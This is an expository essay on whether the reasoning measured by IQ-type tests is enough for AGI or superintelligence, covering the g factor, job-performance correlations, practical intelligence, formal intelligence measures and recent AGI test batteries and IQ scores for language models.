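# Is the intelligence that IQ-type tests measure enough for AGI and superintelligence, or are tacit knowledge and embodied experience needed?

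## The question and the claims it combines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Forecasters disagree about what a machine needs to reach either one. Some think that the reasoning, memory and knowledge sampled by IQ-type tests (sets of short, self-contained mental tasks, scored against a human norm) would be enough. Others think that a machine also needs tacit knowledge (know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words), common sense, a body, or the chance to learn on the job.

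In 2026, TrackingAI, a website that gives IQ-type tests to AI systems, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 150 on the public Mensa Norway test, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. The human average is 100, and on the usual scale fewer than one person in two thousand would reach 150. The figure needs some caution because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, scored 136 on the same public test but only 116 on questions that TrackingAI keeps offline, as CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* noted in April 2025. A score of 116 is still well above average.

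A competent ward nurse can notice, while walking past a bed, that a patient is getting worse. A site foreman can look at a trench after a night of rain and know to order everybody out. Both might score 100 on the Mensa test, which samples neither skill, so we cannot infer from the machine's 150 alone whether it could run the ward.

### How the systems learn, and how researchers test them

GPT-5.4 Pro is a large language model, a program that takes in text and uses a vast number of adjustable numerical settings to compute how probable each possible next word fragment is. Engineers train such a model on an enormous quantity of books, web pages and computer code. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the fragment that actually comes next, then adjusts the settings slightly to make that fragment more probable. Nobody types in facts or rules of grammar, so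 anything the model can say about nursing after this stage comes from what nurses and others wrote down.

Developers then add reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes the set-up. An agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward, a number for how good the agent's situation is. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing one head every time is the best policy with fair coins, but guessing none or two may be better if the coins are badly biased. A player who keeps count will discover this from the results.

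For a language model, the action is a piece of text, such as a proof or a computer program, and the reward can come from software that checks whether the answer is correct. Training makes the kinds of output that earned reward more likely. So a language model gets some experience of its own, though much of it comes from settings with automatic checkers, which are rare on hospital wards.

To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For one well-known benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts contributed graduate-level questions, and the organisers removed every question that a leading model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The first scores, in early 2025, were 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. Low scores at launch are therefore largely a result of how the organisers chose the questions, and they go out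 of date fast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI is advancing faster than the evaluations meant to measure it, and doubts about the reliability of benchmarks are growing. An IQ-type test given to a machine is also a benchmark, but its scale comes from human test-takers.

### Four claims

Arguments about the nurse and the 150 tend to run together four claims:

1. High scores on IQ-type tests show general intelligence (the score claim).
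2. The abilities that such tests sample would suffice for AGI or superintelligence (the sufficiency claim).
3. Tacit knowledge, common sense or the skills of a body can come only through experience of one's own (the experience claim).
4. AGI is therefore further off than the test scores suggest (the delay claim).

The score claim and the sufficiency claim are logically separate, so a psychologist can accept the first and reject the second. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so scores on a few puzzles can be good evidence of abilities the puzzles don't test. Similarly, a high temperature is good evidence of an infection, but it isn't all there is to having one. The inference from test scores to other abilities rests on a pattern found in humans and may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter made this point about memory and mental arithmetic, which psychologists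 once considered hallmarks of intelligence but which are trivial for any computer.

Someone else may accept the sufficiency claim but reject the experience claim, arguing that a strong enough reasoner could work out from records what other people learn by doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this idea in his short story *That Alien Message*, whose characters must reason from only a pattern of flickering stars.

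Some people may agree that experience is necessary but deny that this will delay AGI or superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to this position in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He argued that a machine that learns as the brain does would need rich sensory input, but that video cameras, microphones and touch sensors could easily provide it. The system would also need robot limbs and a speaker if it was to act as well as perceive. He expected the network's starting structure to be a much harder problem, but still thought that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

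The delay claim follows from the experience claim only with two further premises, which people often leave unstated. The first is that AGI requires the knowledge in question, and the second is that machines will acquire the experience slowly. Copying a system can speed up learning, because a thousand copies can practise at once and developers can give all of them what any one has learned. It helps less where feedback takes months, because extra copies do not make a wound heal faster or a foundation settle sooner.

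### What "needing experience" can mean

The claim that experience is needed is also ambiguous. It can mean that a being must have had the experience itself, or only that it needs the structure that experience leaves behind. A nurse may need years on the wards to learn to recognise a deteriorating patient, but she can then do it in a hospital she has never entered before. Her past matters because of what it left in her brain, and a being with the same structure would have the same skill however it acquired that structure. Similarly, a new copy of a trained software model performs just as the original does, even though the copy itself has gone through no training.

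Performing a task requires current information about the situation, which is separate from learning the skill. The nurse has to see this patient today, and the foreman has to know about last night's rain. Without such information, a machine will fail however well it has learned the skill, even if it has read every nursing textbook. A camera or a colleague's description might be enough to supply it. So the fact that a skill takes a person ten years to acquire does not prove that every machine must spend ten years on it.

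Legg and Hutter considered a related question, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. They attributed immediate mastery of a hard problem to experience, and reserved "intelligence" for the ability to adapt and learn as fast as the problem allows. By that definition, the veteran nurse has a real advantage over a bright trainee, but it is largely experience.

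Another question is whether the experience must be first-hand, meaning that it happened to the learner, or can be inherited from others through records such as textbooks, incident reports, photographs and films. A language model's first stage of training consists entirely of inherited experience. Humans also rely heavily on it. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, attributed humanity's dominance to its brains, and listed the accumulation of technical and scientific advances among the things that brains made possible. No single person could rediscover these advances in a lifetime.

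People also inherit an initial brain structure, which Bostrom observed in his earlier paper is laid down by genes and was shaped by evolution over a very long time. A trainee who opens a nursing textbook has this inborn structure and a childhood spent handling objects and watching faces, while a language model has neither. The records may be rich enough to make up for the difference, or they may work only for readers who already know most of what the records leave out.

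### Senses of "intelligence"

Part of the difficulty is that "intelligence" has several meanings. In its narrowest use, it is a test score, and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Legg and Hutter noted that this suits machines badly, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Some psychologists instead equate intelligence with the general factor, or g, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's results on different tests. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought intelligence lay in judgement, which he also called "good sense, practical sense, initiative".

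Definitions of AGI and superintelligence usually require ability across a broad range of human tasks. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence required an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific originality to wisdom and dealing with others. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things, such as holding a conversation, worse than a single human brain. Under this definition, unlimited skill at puzzles would not by itself make a machine superintelligent. The claim that IQ-type intelligence is enough therefore holds only if the abilities that the puzzles test also produce wisdom and social skill.

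Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human beings at all. They went through the definitions that psychologists had offered, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

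The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
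- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The formula multiplies the reward the agent can expect in each possible environment by that environment's weight, then adds up the results. Every extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

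The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They found that IQ tests rely on the same principle. For example, a sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

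Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores poorly on this measure. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but that environment has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in any other. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that the program can exploit.

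The formula has serious drawbacks as a measure of real systems. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, conceded that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also change with the reference computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well a human would do, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. An agent could therefore have a high $\Upsilon$ without a human range of abilities, or the reverse.

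For those who adopt the formula, intelligence requires no particular body, since any channel for actions and observations will do. But the agent has to find out which environment it is in, and any reward it misses while doing so lowers its total. Learning from first-hand experience is therefore part of intelligence in this sense, though many people would contrast the two.

Yudkowsky used "intelligence" in a similarly broad sense in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI published in 2007. He complained that people associate the word with "booksmarts" and think of a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date. When people say that success also takes other qualities, such as charisma, he replied that charisma comes from the brain too. They also cite guns and money as things that intelligence cannot match or obtain, but he pointed out that humans invented both. His archetype of intelligence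 is human beings in general, who reached the Moon despite having no claws or armour. He also asked, sarcastically, why an AI should need a robot body before it could do anything interesting over the internet.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a helpless professor, but it makes the word "intelligence" cover a great deal. The forum post *The Futility of Intelligence* likened the concept to phlogiston and vitalism, old scientific theories that named a phenomenon without explaining it. That seems too harsh, since Legg and Hutter's version at least ranks simple agents in a sensible order. But Yudkowsky's reply does not support the sufficiency claim. The people who reached the Moon had hands and could draw on thousands of years of other people's trial and error, so their success does not show what the abilities in a Mensa test could do alone. Inferring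 from a score of 150 that a machine has what took humanity to the Moon requires changing the meaning of "intelligence" partway through the argument.

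## What IQ tests measure in people and what they leave out

Psychologists who make an IQ test first give it to a norm group, a large sample that resembles the population, usually in separate age bands. They then express each person's raw score (more or less the number of correct answers) as a distance from the norm group's average. The unit of distance is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. By convention, the average becomes 100 and each standard deviation becomes 15 points:

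$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{average of the norm group}}{\text{standard deviation of the norm group}}$$

Someone two standard deviations above the average has an IQ of 130, and only about 2% of people score higher. An IQ score shows what share of people someone outscores, not how much intelligence they have, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100.

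### The general factor

In 1904, a year before Binet's test appeared, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found that scores on different mental tests are also nearly always positively correlated. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads.

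Test-makers have strengthened this pattern through their choice of questions. The philosopher of psychology Devin Sanchez Curry describes in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* how they dropped questions that high scorers on the rest of the test did not answer especially well. They also dropped questions that did not favour people with degrees and high incomes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman found the pattern in school marks before IQ tests existed.

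Factor analysis is a method for summarising such correlations. It starts by supposing that each person's score on a test depends partly on one common factor, g, and partly on things peculiar to that test. A test's correlation with g is its g loading, written $\lambda$. If g is all that two tests $i$ and $j$ have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

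Suppose that vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with pattern puzzles and at 0.48 with mental arithmetic, and that puzzles and arithmetic correlate at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for arithmetic, multiplied in pairs, reproduce all three correlations. This fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because with three tests some set of loadings almost always works. With ten tests, ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations. In real data a single factor reproduces much of the pattern, and this is the evidence for g. Tasks outside the test room can have loadings too, and the psychologist Linda Gottfredson (2003) uses them to compare how mentally demanding different tasks are.

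We can't determine what g is from the correlations alone, because several theories could explain them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson, a later British psychologist, showed that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop during childhood, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument.

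A single factor also leaves something over, because some tests correlate with each other more strongly than their g loadings imply. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a map of these clusters, and it combines the work of Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. In its usual form it has three levels:

- At the top is g, though Horn himself doubted that it was a real ability.
- Below it are broad abilities. They include fluid reasoning (solving new problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), working memory, retrieval from long-term memory, visual and auditory processing, and speed.
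- At the bottom are dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for a string of digits.

Some versions of the model of mental abilities provisionally include touch, movement and specialist knowledge, which ordinary IQ tests hardly measure. Researchers based the model on differences between people, although some now use it to define AGI.

### Scores and job performance

Gottfredson's definition of general intelligence, which Lubinski (2004) quotes, includes the ability to "learn quickly and learn from experience" and excludes mere "book learning". If IQ tests measure intelligence in that sense, high scorers should do better at work as well as at puzzles. In support of this, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated in 1998 that mental ability and job performance have a correlation of 0.51, which became the standard estimate.

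In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trace how that number rose from an initial 0.28. The data came from a large programme in which the US Employment Service gave an aptitude test, mostly to people already in jobs, and compared the scores with supervisors' ratings. Random error in the ratings lowers the observed correlation. Hunter estimated the ratings' reliability at 0.60, so he divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 and got 0.36.

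Hunter then corrected for range restriction. If the people in a job all have similar test scores, the scores cannot predict much about how they differ, even if they would predict well among everyone who might apply. He calculated that scores within a job spread only about two-thirds as widely as in the whole workforce. Correcting for this raised the estimate by 42%, to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues rejected the second correction. The employers had not used the aptitude test for hiring, so they could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, by choosing people on some other basis, such as an interview, that correlates with the test. Sackett and colleagues calculated that this has little effect. To narrow the range as much as Hunter supposed, the other basis would have to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more, and the highest correlations they could find were around 0.50. Without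 the correction, and after adding later American studies and two European reviews, they arrived at an average of 0.31.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, replied that Hunter had not guessed the spread. The test's manual reports it for each sample, and it was narrow. They prefer the figures of Hunter, Schmidt and Le, who argued in 2006 that the older estimates were about 25% too low. This is a serious reply, because a calculation of how much hiring could narrow the range does not refute a measurement of how narrow it was. But nobody has a good explanation for what narrowed it, as Cucina and Hayes concede in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, even though they defend the higher estimate.

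Their own main objection is to the supervisors' ratings. When they averaged older studies by Hunter, mental ability correlated at only 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests in which people carried out parts of the job. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction. Supervisors may also reward people for being punctual or pleasant to work with, which hands-on tests don't measure.

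The labour market has changed as well. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the correlation at 0.22 in data from this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity*, also found a steep fall over time, which they attribute to education. Employers increasingly demand degrees, so applicants for a given job are already similar in ability.

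A person with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, can illustrate what the rival correlations between IQ and job performance mean. The best forecast of this person's performance, in standard deviations above the average worker, is twice the correlation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for. The last column assumes that both scores and performance follow a bell curve.

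| Correlation | Expected performance | Share of variation explained | Chance of below-average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (Schmidt and Hunter) | 1.02 standard deviations above average | 26% | about 12% |
| 0.31 (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.62 standard deviations above average | 10% | about 26% |
| 0.22 (data from this century) | 0.44 standard deviations above average | 5% | about 33% |

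The low figures are probably the right ones for an employer predicting how bosses will rate today's applicants. The hands-on results seem more relevant to what abilities the work itself requires, and they suggest a correlation nearer 0.5. Even that leaves about three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. We can't assume that tacit knowledge explains the rest, because people also differ in diligence, health and luck.

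Cucina and Hayes cite Hunter's finding that job knowledge was the best predictor of performance, and they put the correlation between job knowledge and mental ability at 0.50. Plausibly, then, clever people do better at work largely because they learn the job faster, though they still have to learn it.

### Practical intelligence

The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner proposed that a separate ability, "practical intelligence", determines how well people learn from experience. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) sets out the theory. Academic problems, including most IQ questions, are already formulated, include all the necessary information and have one right answer. Practical problems are often vague, lack some of the information, and have several acceptable solutions, each with drawbacks. A ward nurse, for example, has to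 notice that a patient is deteriorating without being asked to look for it.

The paper cites cases in which people's practical skill did not match their test performance. Grocery shoppers who could work out which item was the better value did less well on a written mathematics test. Among racetrack gamblers, skill at predicting the odds with complex calculations was unrelated to IQ.

To measure practical intelligence, the researchers collected incidents from which people in an occupation had learned something that nobody had taught them. One Army company commander, whose superior interfered in everything, learned to bring him only the problems that the commander could not solve himself. The researchers turned such incidents into written scenarios, each with a list of possible responses. In one scenario, a manager has two quarrelling subordinates, and the responses include seeing them separately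 and bringing them together. Test takers rate each response, and their scores depend on how closely their ratings match a standard, usually the opinions of experts.

According to Hedlund and colleagues, scores on tacit-knowledge tests usually have only trivial correlations with measures of general intelligence (g). Higher-ranking people tend to score better on these tests, but in two studies people with more years in a job or organisation scored worse. Hedlund and colleagues suggest that time in a job does not guarantee learning, and that people who learn may move on sooner.

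Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998) ran the largest military test of the idea, reported in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership*. They gave 562 US Army officers a tacit-knowledge test for their level of command, a similar test designed for business managers, and a test of verbal reasoning, then compared the results with ratings of each officer's leadership. At all three levels of command, the military tacit-knowledge test predicted the ratings better than verbal reasoning, the managers' test or experience.

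This is weaker support than it looks. A single verbal test is a limited measure of g, and officers have already passed the Army's selection, which narrows their range of ability. The tacit-knowledge test also beat verbal reasoning at predicting ratings, which mental ability predicts poorly anyway. In another Army project that Cucina and Hayes describe, mental ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings but at 0.65 with a broader measure of soldiering that included knowledge tests and hands-on tasks.

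Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, disputed the claim by Sternberg and his colleagues that practical intelligence is a general factor distinct from g and predicts success at least as well. She argued that they had ignored contrary evidence and reported their results selectively, and that a handful of poorly documented studies in five occupations could not displace g, whatever the results. According to Riot IQ, which sells intelligence tests, she also objected that the theory needs practical intelligence to be both specific to a context and general across contexts.

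Sternberg answered her in the same journal with *Our research program validating the triarchic theory of successful intelligence* (2003). As the title indicates, he rested his case on the wider research programme behind his theory, which divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. Brody (2003) criticised that wider programme too. He compared the three abilities with other measures of intelligence and argued that even his corrected correlations might be too low. Schools had nominated the students for a special programme at Yale, and he thought they had probably picked the intellectually talented, which would narrow the range of ability and lower the correlations. He conceded that nobody could establish the exact values.

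Gottfredson's charge of contradiction seems to me her least persuasive point, since a general ability to learn could produce knowledge that is useful only in particular settings. But such an ability sounds very much like her own definition of general intelligence. Sternberg's side also made a more modest claim in *Academic and practical intelligence*, where Grigorenko and colleagues accept that conventional tests predict performance "at least to some degree" and do not want to replace them. The evidence supports this modest claim better than it supports a second general factor. People learn useful things on the job that a high IQ does not guarantee they will know.

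These tests can measure only part of that knowledge, because someone has to put each lesson into words to make it a question. An officer who reads on the test that his platoon is exhausted may choose the right response, yet fail to notice the exhaustion in the field.

### Rational judgement

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that intelligent people often judge badly, and that IQ tests do not detect this. He illustrates the point with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married.

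Most people can follow this reasoning once someone tells them to consider both cases, but they are not inclined to do so unprompted. An IQ test makes it obvious that every question calls for effort, so it measures how well people reason when they try. It shows little about when they will make that effort, or whether they will examine a belief that suits them. Curry cites Stanovich's book to support the claim that IQ only weakly predicts rationality. Curry also holds that IQ does not predict prudence or social intelligence at all, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of intelligence as broad as Gottfredson's.

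### Why the inference works in people

Despite these gaps, IQ tests can predict performance on tasks that don't resemble their questions. Cucina and Hayes mention a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning scores correlated at about 0.27 with accuracy in shooting a handgun at a stationary target. But this correlation was found in people, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 150 on the Mensa Norway test doesn't imply that it can shoot well.

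The correlation holds in people because they have much in common. They share a brain design, so an illness or a lucky set of genes can affect many abilities at once. They have similar bodies, and nearly all grew up among other people and handled objects from infancy. Those who find reasoning easy also tend to stay in school longer and take on harder work, which teaches them more. The theories about g all rely on facts like these, whether the cause is one underlying resource, many overlapping processes or abilities that help one another grow.

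Factor analysis also misses abilities that everyone has to about the same degree, because it works on differences between people. Nearly every adult can recognise a cup from any angle and knows that spilled water will not flow back into it. Questions about this would be useless in an IQ test because everybody would get them right. An examiner can assume that any person taking the test has such abilities, but can't assume that a machine does.

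The participants in the job studies already held the jobs being studied, so the correlations compare working nurses with other working nurses. They don't estimate how well a brilliant reasoner with no training would do on a ward.

How a machine's abilities are related depends on how engineers built and trained it. A pocket calculator is perfect at arithmetic but has no vocabulary, a combination no human has. Language models have a much more even range of abilities. Because they learn many skills from the same text, their abilities may well rise together and produce a general factor. But that factor might not connect the same abilities as the human one, and only tests on machines can show which abilities it connects.

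## IQ-type tests applied to AI systems

### AGI defined by a test battery

In October 2025, 33 researchers turned the CHC map of human abilities into a definition of AGI that gives a machine a score out of 100. Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop CHC theory, was one of them. So were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the techniques behind language models, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of those models. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities worth 10% each and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

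| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
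| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words into alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
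| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Most of GPT-5's gain came in reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. The model still lost half the marks for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) and failed the tests of adaptation. One of these is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test taker must work out the sorting rule while the examiner says only "right" or "wrong".

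Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they retained nothing from one conversation to the next. Users can compensate by supplying the relevant documents in each new conversation or by connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and do not count them as memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left tests of motor skill and touch out of their battery because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that the battery omits, out of the sixteen abilities in McGrew's version of the CHC map. Hendrycks and colleagues also excluded economically valuable specialist know-how, so the knowledge questions cover only what most well-educated people have come across.

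A machine could therefore score 100% without knowing how to run a hospital ward. On this definition, AGI does not require a nurse's tacit knowledge or physical abilities, but that follows from how Hendrycks and colleagues chose to define AGI rather than from evidence about nursing. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Someone who doubts that a machine with an IQ of 150 could do the nurse's job is asking about Replacement AI.

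The battery specifies kinds of task rather than fixed questions, and people grade the answers by hand. Developers therefore can't train a model on the exact questions, but two graders may give the same model different scores. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used machine scores from their table that November. The 57% is therefore the score of a 2025 model and doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

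### Adding up an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A machine with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, which would limit it badly in practice. The total hides this because it is an ordinary average, in which a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. With each of GPT-5's abilities marked out of 100, the sum is:

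$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57$$

A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more heavily. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 and GPT-4 both get 0% by this method.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$, where $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$:

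$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. With negative values of $p$, weak scores lower the result even more. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The formula breaks down at a score of zero when $p$ is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The paper's table therefore gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is zero. The result depends heavily on which tiny number is used. If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead of zero, its geometric mean would be about 39%. A score of 30% would raise its ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but would raise its geometric mean from 16% to 54%.

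Fourati is right that a strong ability does not always compensate for a missing one. But a strict average such as the geometric mean would put the general intelligence of a well-educated adult who is deaf from birth close to zero, because that person would score close to zero for auditory processing. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides up the abilities. Fourati shows that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of the separate reasoning tests, because the model scored zero for adaptation.

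The ten separate scores are more useful than the 57% and 24% figures, neither of which measures how close a model is to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting all ten alongside the total.

### Comparing machines with actual people

Hendrycks and colleagues did not report how a sample of adults scored on their battery. They say that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, not just a college education. Many adults cannot do calculus, so the typical adult would also score below 100%, but nobody knows how far below.

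Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is meant to fill this gap. It proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, a system's percentile is the share of the human sample that it beats. Shane Legg, a co-author, had wanted a definition of intelligence in 2007 that did not depend on human beings.

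Eight of the faculties are basic ones:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or movements)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the human median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

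The two frameworks would treat the same product differently. DeepMind would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, so a model that kept good notes between conversations could earn credit for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a contortion. DeepMind leaves speed out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware, but it still wants evaluators to measure it.

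DeepMind's list includes more of what critics say IQ tests miss. Stanovich complained that an IQ test doesn't show when people will make the effort to think, which DeepMind's list covers under metacognition and executive functions. But in March 2026 there were few, if any, good tests of these faculties for machines. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The framework paper includes profiles of three hypothetical systems but no real ones.

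DeepMind later launched a reliability test with 544 prompts, which checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Ordinary IQ tests are designed on the assumption that people have this reliability, since an adult who can tell you today which of two boxes is heavier can also tell you tomorrow.

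### What an IQ score means for a machine

TrackingAI compares AI systems with people by converting the systems' answers into IQ scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's reported score of 150 came from the public Mensa Norway test. o3 scored 136 on that test, a score that about one person in 120 would match or exceed. It scored 116 on the offline questions, which about one person in seven would match or exceed.

The most likely reason for the gap is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Language models learn from web pages, where people discuss the answers to well-known puzzles. Developers sometimes also train models on material that closely resembles a test, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "juicing" the numbers. They recommend rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones to check whether a model still succeeds. Harder offline questions,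 or a less accurate human norm for them, might also explain the gap between o3's scores, so we can't just subtract 20 points from every public score.

Even with entirely new questions, there is a problem of measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same underlying ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. Factor analysts write the score $x$ on a test as:

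$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the ability, with the average set at zero, and $\lambda$ is the test's loading, as in the previous section. $\tau$ is the expected score of someone with average ability, and $\varepsilon$ covers luck and anything peculiar to the test. The test is invariant only if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same in both groups. An English vocabulary test is not invariant between native speakers and people who started learning English last year. The learners have a lower $\tau$, so the test would make them look less intelligent than they are.

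An IQ-type test can overstate or understate a machine's general ability. In people, memory for a short list of digits tends to go with reasoning ability, which is why IQ tests can include it. On the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got full marks for remembering short texts but none for reasoning, so its memory score did not indicate broader ability. On the other hand, a model that sees badly may fail a visual puzzle even though it could easily have found the rule. If a tester describes the picture in words to avoid this, the tester solves part of the puzzle for the model by picking out the shapes that matter.

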